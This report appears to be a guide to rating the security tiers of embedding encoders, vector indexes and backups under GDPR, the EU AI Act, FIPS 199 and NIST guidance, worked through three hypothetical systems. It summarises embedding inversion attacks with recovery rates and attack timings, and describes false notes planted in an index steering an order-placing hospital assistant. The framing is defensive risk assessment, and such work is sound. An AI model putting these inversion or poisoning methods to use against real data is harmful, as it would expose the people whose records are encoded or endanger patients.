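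The opinion concerns trained models, so it can be applied to stored vectors only by analogy. The analogy may understate the risk of an index, because an organisation builds an index to find particular records, while a model isn't usually meant to return its training records. The Board's emphasis on tested resistance to attack is still a better guide than a supplier's description of embeddings as "one-way".

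Regulators haven't always agreed on whether models store personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data in its weights, but that data protection law still applies to the inputs and outputs of systems built on such models. The argument about weights doesn't by itself extend to a vector database, because the database holds a separate entry for each passage.

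Germany's conference of data protection authorities published guidance on RAG in October 2025. The authorities accept that RAG can make answers more accurate and easier to trace, but warn that adding it doesn't remedy unlawful processing in the training of the underlying language model. They expect operators to assess each system individually, including its reference documents and vector database. The guidance doesn't bind courts, which could decide differently about the vectors in a particular index.

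### Face templates and other biometric data

Biometric templates have a clearer legal status than text embeddings. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A face template fits this definition closely. Organisations may not process biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

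Whether an embedding counts as biometric data still depends partly on how it is used. Under recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph is biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. If a company uses image vectors to help staff find pictures of wheelchairs, the vectors would normally fall outside the definition, even if a face appears in one of the pictures. Using the same vectors to find every picture of a particular nurse could bring them within it. A speaker embedding raises the same question when a call centre uses it to recognise callers.

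A system can process special category data under the GDPR without being in the biometric part of the AI Act's high-risk list. Annex III of the Act excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. This exclusion may cover a door camera that compares a nurse's face with the template on file for that badge. The European Data Protection Board treats such one-to-one checks, as well as searches through many faces, as processing of special category data.

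Where the templates are stored also affects what regulators accept. In a 2024 opinion on face recognition for airport passengers, the Board found that only two of the storage arrangements it examined could be compatible with the GDPR's principles. In one, passengers hold their own templates. In the other, a central database holds the templates encrypted with keys that only the passengers have. In both cases, a thief who copies the central system gets no usable template.

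### FIPS 199 and the information a system holds

The US federal method leaves the component's function aside and starts from the information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for the federal government, published FIPS 199 in 2004. Federal agencies have to use it for systems other than national security systems, and private companies can adopt it voluntarily. It rates each type of information separately:

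security category = {(confidentiality, level), (integrity, level), (availability, level)}

The level is low if a loss could have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, moderate if the effect could be serious, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic. Public information can go without a confidentiality rating. For a whole system, the agency rates each of the three properties at the highest level assigned to any type of information the system holds.

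Suppose a federal veterans' hospital keeps three types of information in one index. The levels here are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaflets | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Patient letters | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Staff search queries | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

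If the index held only leaflets, its confidentiality level would be low, because FIPS 199 gives every system at least that level to protect its own settings and functions. Loading the letters raises the confidentiality, integrity and availability levels, although the software stays the same. A companion standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest of the three as the overall level, which determines the starting set of security controls. Here the overall level is high because of integrity, so an agency that considered only leakage would have chosen too few controls.

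FIPS 199 doesn't mention embeddings, so it doesn't settle whether a vector has the same security category as the letter it encodes. The question matters mainly for an index or backup that holds only vectors, because if a system also holds the readable letters, they already set its level. For a vector-only system, the agency has to estimate the harm if a thief obtained the vectors, using the kinds of recovery test described earlier.

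The levels measure the possible harm from a loss and leave out its likelihood, so encrypting a disk doesn't lower the category of the information on it. People could reasonably disagree about whether a slow or unreliable inversion attack supports a lower level. One reading is that it does, because the thief would learn less. Another is that the attack's weakness affects only likelihood and shouldn't lower the level, because a thief may succeed later with a better method. The standard doesn't resolve this, so the agency should record which reading it used.

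### What NIST's AI documents say about embeddings

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and sets no risk tiers. It recommends that organisations map the risks and benefits of every component of an AI system, including third-party software and data. Organisations following the framework should therefore assess encoders and vector databases, even if these components produce no content.

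The generative AI profile that NIST published in 2024 to accompany the framework lists the analysis of embeddings among techniques for explaining how a generative system behaves. This use of embeddings has no bearing on whether a thief could invert them.

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning catalogues attacks and defences. The attacks include data reconstruction, membership inference, inference of a dataset's properties, and attacks through documents that a RAG system retrieves. The report gives testers a common vocabulary for these attacks but does not assign a risk level to any component. An agency that wants a risk level for its vector database has to determine it from FIPS 199 and its own evidence about the data.

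## Assigning the tier, with worked cases

FIPS 199 assigns levels to information and the AI Act classifies uses, but an organisation still has to enter a tier for its vector database in a register. It could rate the component low because it generates nothing, copy the tier of the source data, rate the use of the whole system, or rate the leakage it has measured. Three hypothetical systems show where these methods disagree:

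- A shop's product search holds 80,000 public descriptions written by the shop's staff. Shoppers see the results and choose for themselves.
- A hospital assistant searches 10,000 short triage notes that contain patients' names. It can order tests and medicines without a doctor's approval.
- A company's backup holds the vectors and record numbers of 2 million staff messages, without the text. No application searches it.

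The levels below come from FIPS 199. The hospital rates the confidentiality of its notes as moderate, and the company rates its messages the same way.

| Method | Product search | Hospital assistant | Message backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low by default | Low | Low | Low |
| Tier of the source data | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Use of the whole system | Low | High | Low |
| Measured leakage | Low | Moderate | Low or moderate, depending on the attack |

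### Arguments for and against each method

The best argument for a low default tier is that it leaves more time to review the language model, which writes any harmful answer. The main objection is that the rating ignores what the organisation does with the component, so an index would get the same tier whether it held public leaflets or psychiatric notes.

Giving embeddings the same tier as their source data has the most published support. Morris and colleagues want organisations to protect embeddings "technically and perhaps legally" as they would the text. Zhang and colleagues treat sharing the embeddings of confidential documents with another company as equivalent to sharing the documents. Elaasar and Lopes ask only for access controls and retention rules that suit the source text. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and agencies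 from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. The guidance doesn't mention embeddings, but an embedding is the output of an encoder.

The best argument for this method is that it needs no test and stays valid when someone publishes a better attack. The main objection is that it covers only disclosure, so the hospital's index would be rated moderate whether the assistant summarised notes or ordered medicines from them.

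Rating by use corrects that by starting from what the whole system does to people, as the AI Act does with its list of high-risk uses. The main objection is that this method can underrate sensitive data that nobody uses to make decisions. It would rate the message backup low, for example, even if a thief could read it.

Measured leakage is the only method based on evidence about the vectors themselves. An organisation gets credit for protections that work, and two indexes of equally sensitive text can get different ratings if one is much harder to invert. The main objection is that the result depends on the attack as well as the vectors. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes face recognition models trained to resist inversion. Attackers could re-identify at least 30% of users from the models that were still at least 80% accurate. Attacks also improve, so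 a test today can't set a permanent rating.

### A procedure that combines them

No published standard sets out the following procedure. The confidentiality rating starts at the source data's tier and can be lowered based on measured leakage. The integrity rating accounts for how the system is used.

1. List each store separately, including the live index, query logs, caches and backups.
2. Set the confidentiality level of each store at the highest level of any data that went into it.
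3. Lower that level only if a test on the organisation's own data supports it.
4. Rate integrity by who can write to the store and what acts on the results.
5. Take the higher of the two levels as the tier.
6. Record the reasons, and the changes that would require a new rating.

The procedure leaves out availability because an organisation can usually rebuild an index from its documents. If staff need the search in an emergency, the organisation should rate availability too and take the highest of the three ratings.

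### When a test can lower the confidentiality level

Step 3 needs the most care, because a weak attack makes any index look safe. If the database stores readable passages beside the vectors, the test is pointless and the level stays the same. Otherwise, the attacker in the test must know how the organisation protects its vectors. For example, a tester who attacked secretly scaled vectors without first scaling them back to length 1 might wrongly conclude that the scaling protects the data. The tester should also search the vectors for sensitive subjects, since a thief may want only one fact, such as a diagnosis.

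Running several attacks helps. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses vec2text, GEIA, and Song and Raghunathan's word-prediction attack on clinical notes and on a collection with 27 types of personal information. It measures how accurately each attack predicts sensitive tokens and how much probability the attack gives to the right token. The probability is worth reporting because an attack that ranks the correct surname second counts as a miss for accuracy, but a thief with a staff list could still pick out the name.

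The rule of three, which allows for a true recovery rate of up to 3/n after n failed attempts, also sets the size of the test. Suppose the index holds N vectors, and the organisation would accept the lower level only if at most k of them were recoverable. The tester then needs about

n = 3N/k

failed attempts and no successes. With 10,000 notes and a limit of ten, that means 3,000 attempts. With 2 million messages and the same limit, it means 600,000, which would take about 28 days on one graphics processor at four seconds each. The organisation should choose k before the test, because it will be tempted to choose a generous limit afterwards.

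Even a large test covers only the attacks that the tester ran. A cautious organisation might therefore lower the level by at most one step and repeat the test every year.

### Rating integrity

The table gives starting levels for integrity. It assumes that a false result could injure someone or cost a lot of money.

| Who can write to the index | A person reads the source documents | A person relies on a generated answer | Software acts on the result |
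|---|---|---|---|
| A few named staff | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Many staff, or outside partners | Low | Moderate | High |
| Anyone | Moderate | Moderate | High |

An organisation should depart from these levels when the possible harm is unusually small or large. A low rating is enough in every cell if the worst outcome is a wrong stationery order. If three pharmacists maintain a table of doses that software applies automatically, a high rating is better than a moderate one.

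Anyone whose text reaches an index through a form, an email or another system can write to it. NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of every change, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. This record helps investigators find a false document after it has done harm, but it doesn't keep the document out. An organisation should therefore move up a row only if someone checks outside text before it enters the index.

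### Why take the higher level

US federal agencies already set a system's overall rating to the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains that the three depend heavily on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password to read the hospital's notes can also change them.

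The rules for US national security systems differ. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems, keeps the three levels separate. The committee says this matches security controls to risks more precisely and leaves agencies with fewer adjustments to make later.

A register that gives each system a single tier can use the higher of its two ratings, but it should also record both. The hospital's security team could then see that the assistant's high tier comes from the danger of false orders, so the team should check incoming notes before it pays for stronger encryption.

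### Changes that require a new rating

| Change | Rating to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder, or shorter pieces of text | Confidentiality | Recovery can change greatly |
| Longer storage | Confidentiality | A thief gets more vectors, and attacks have longer to improve |
| New data source | Both | The data may be more sensitive, or come from people nobody has checked |
| New host, or new accounts that can export vectors | Confidentiality | A protection may not work against the new people |
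| Agent given a new tool | Integrity | A false document can now cause an action |

A new encoder isn't safer just because nobody has attacked it yet. Zhang and colleagues expect ZSInvert's correction model to work even on future encoders. While changing encoders, the organisation also holds two vectors for every text, and it should delete the old set, including copies in backups.

Longer storage raises the risk even when the encoder is private. Suppose a service logs 5,000 query vectors a week. If it clears the log weekly, a thief gets 5,000 vectors, far fewer than the 50,000 or so that vec2vec needs. If an engineer extends storage to one year, the log reaches 50,000 in the tenth week and eventually holds 260,000.

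NSA recommends verifying a model again each time new data or user feedback goes into it, and it makes sense to re-rate an index in the same way. The organisation should do this for each new source, such as a newly connected mailbox, because it can't repeat the rating for every document.

The person responsible for an index may never hear when an agent that reads from it gets a new tool, because a different team approves the tool and the index, encoder and documents stay the same. The register should therefore list every application that reads from each index, and whoever approves a tool should have to notify the people responsible for the indexes the agent reads from.

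### Case 1: public product search

The shop's descriptions are public, so the confidentiality rating is low. A few named staff write them and shoppers read the product pages themselves, so the integrity rating is low too. The index gets a low tier and doesn't need an inversion test.

Suppose the shop also logs the vector of each search beside the customer's account number to improve its recommendations. Searches are short, and short texts are the easiest to recover. Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of Quora questions averaging about 16 tokens word for word. A search for a pregnancy test or a book on bankruptcy reveals something the customer may not have told anyone. The query log should therefore start at moderate, even though the index is low. The shop could avoid the extra work by deleting the log every day or not storing the vectors at all.

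Two ordinary business decisions would also change the index's rating. If the shop loads descriptions of unreleased products, the index holds trade secrets until launch. If it lets outside sellers write their own descriptions, anyone could write to the index, and a seller could tune a description to rank first for every search about child car seats. The integrity rating would then rise to moderate.

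### Case 2: a hospital index behind an assistant that places orders

The notes are moderate for confidentiality, and a test is unlikely to lower that. In the clinical notes experiment, vec2text recovered 89.2% of full names from notes of 32 tokens. If the hospital's 10,000 notes were like those and each contained one name, a thief would recover about

10,000 × 0.892 = 8,920 full names

The thief would also recover about 2,600 notes word for word. The experiment kept only notes that contained a name, so the thief would recover fewer names from an index where some notes don't. If 3,000 of the 10,000 notes included a name, the thief would recover about 2,680 names. This estimate also depends on the hospital's encoder being as easy to invert as GTR-base and on the thief having an inverter trained for notes of this length.

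No experiment supports applying the 89% to an index of long chunks. If the hospital stored 10,000 chunks of 400 tokens each, the same multiplication would again give 8,920 names, but Morris and colleagues didn't test beyond 128 tokens, and accuracy was already falling at that length. A three-token name makes up 9% of a 32-token note and less than 1% of a 400-token chunk, so it probably has much less influence on the vector.

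The long chunks aren't necessarily safe either, because a letter may repeat the patient's name in the heading, the greeting and every paragraph. If the name appeared ten times, it would make up 7.5% of the chunk, nearly as much as in the short note. The hospital has to measure recovery on its own chunks, and their confidentiality rating stays at moderate until it does.

Integrity is the larger risk. Many clinicians write notes, outside doctors send text that staff copy into them, and the assistant places orders by itself. The table rates this risk as high, so the system's tier is high. A perfect result in the inversion test wouldn't change that, because a false allergy entry could still reach the assistant.

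The hospital could lower the integrity rating to moderate by requiring a doctor to approve each order, but only if doctors catch the errors. The hospital can test this in a copy of the system by planting 50 false notes and counting how many of the resulting orders the doctors reject. If the doctors approve most of these orders, the tier should stay high. Showing the source note beside each proposed order would probably help, because a doctor who sees only "penicillin allergy: choose alternative" has no way to tell that the note is false.

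Removing the assistant's ability to place orders would also lower the integrity rating, and with it the overall system rating, to moderate. The hospital could then use the assistant for summaries while improving its checks on incoming notes.

### Case 3: a vectors-only backup of staff messages

This backup contains no text, but the messages it encodes include complaints about managers, salary discussions and occasional passwords, so confidentiality starts at moderate. The company used a commercial encoder that anyone can query, and most messages are under 30 tokens, the length at which inversion works best.

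The closest published evidence is the test on Enron emails. Zhang and colleagues inverted each email in only 30 seconds, because three rounds of their method were enough to reveal the subject. One email mentioned St. Lucie County, said the writer was printing something, and celebrated a picture that was making money. The reconstruction was clumsy but included all three points.

Inverting all 2 million messages this way would take almost two years on one graphics processor, but a thief could search the vectors for "formal complaint", invert the 500 closest matches, and have the most damaging messages in about four hours.

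A private encoder would prevent that search, but it wouldn't justify a lower level without a test. The method of Jha and colleagues translates vectors into the space of a known encoder, and the backup holds forty times as many vectors as the method needs. Messages full of company jargon might translate badly, and the company could find out by running the attack itself.

Integrity risk is low while the backup sits in storage, because nothing reads it, but an altered vector would affect live search once someone restores the backup. The company can guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of the backup elsewhere and checking the backup against it before restoring, a standard precaution that NSA recommends. The tier is therefore moderate.

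Encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere would lower the rating for theft of the backup alone. A better solution is to stop keeping the backup, since the company still has the messages and can rebuild the index by encoding them again. At 30 tokens each, 2 million messages come to 60 million tokens, which would cost about $6 to encode at the 2023 price of OpenAI's encoder. The company would have to wait for the rebuild after a failure, but it would have one less store to protect.

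Deleting the backup also solves a retention problem. Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organisation that keeps only embeddings to meet data minimisation rules may unknowingly be keeping recoverable text. If the company promises to delete messages after two years but keeps backups for seven, a backup made just before a message's deletion date would keep that text for up to seven years after that date.

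### What it costs to rate everything high

An organisation could avoid these judgments by giving every embedding component a high tier. This would protect it from an outdated register and from a reviewer who underestimates a new attack.

Rating every embedding component high can require many more security controls than rating each one individually. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires 156 controls for a low system, 323 for a moderate one and 410 for a high one, according to its *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. Suppose an organisation has 60 embedding components, of which 40 are low, 15 moderate and five high. Rated individually, they need 13,135 controls in total (40 × 156 + 15 × 323 + 5 × 410). If all 60 were rated high, they would need 24,600, or 87% more.

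Counting controls is a rough way to measure cost, because some take an afternoon to implement and others take months. NIST also points out that an organisation saves money by implementing a control, such as a login service or a locked data centre, once for many systems. If an organisation puts all its indexes on a single well-protected platform, the extra cost of a high tier for each may be small.

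Even with sharing, reviews take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer has to spend as long on the leaflet search as on the assistant that orders medicines, the assistant gets less attention. A heavy process also encourages teams to avoid it, for example by setting up an unregistered vector database on a spare server.

### A low-rated encoder inside a high-rated system

Even in a high-tier system like the hospital assistant, NIST applies each control only to the components that perform or support the function that control protects. An encoder has no user accounts, for example, so rules about passwords don't apply to it. If an organisation removes a control, NIST requires it to record the reason and get the responsible officials' approval.

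An encoder can therefore be rated low in the software catalogue and still serve the hospital, as long as the rating covers only the model file. A file that anyone can download contains nothing confidential. A running encoder service is different because it receives the text itself, which reveals more than the vectors do. If several departments share a service that logs requests or caches results, it needs at least the highest confidentiality level of any text they send.

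The simplest arrangement is for each system to run its own copy of the approved file. The hospital's access controls then protect its copy, which never receives another department's text. Small encoders need little memory. GTR-base has 110 million parameters, according to Jha and colleagues, and takes up about 440 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. The largest encoder they tested has 4 billion parameters and needs about 16 gigabytes, so an organisation using a model of that size has more reason to share one service and give it a higher risk rating.

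A separate copy doesn't protect against tampering with the original. Someone who replaced the file in the catalogue could change the search results in every system that loaded it, including the one that orders medicines. The hospital should record the hash of the version it tested and refuse to load any other. The catalogue entry can then keep its low tier, because the hospital no longer relies on the catalogue to keep the file intact.
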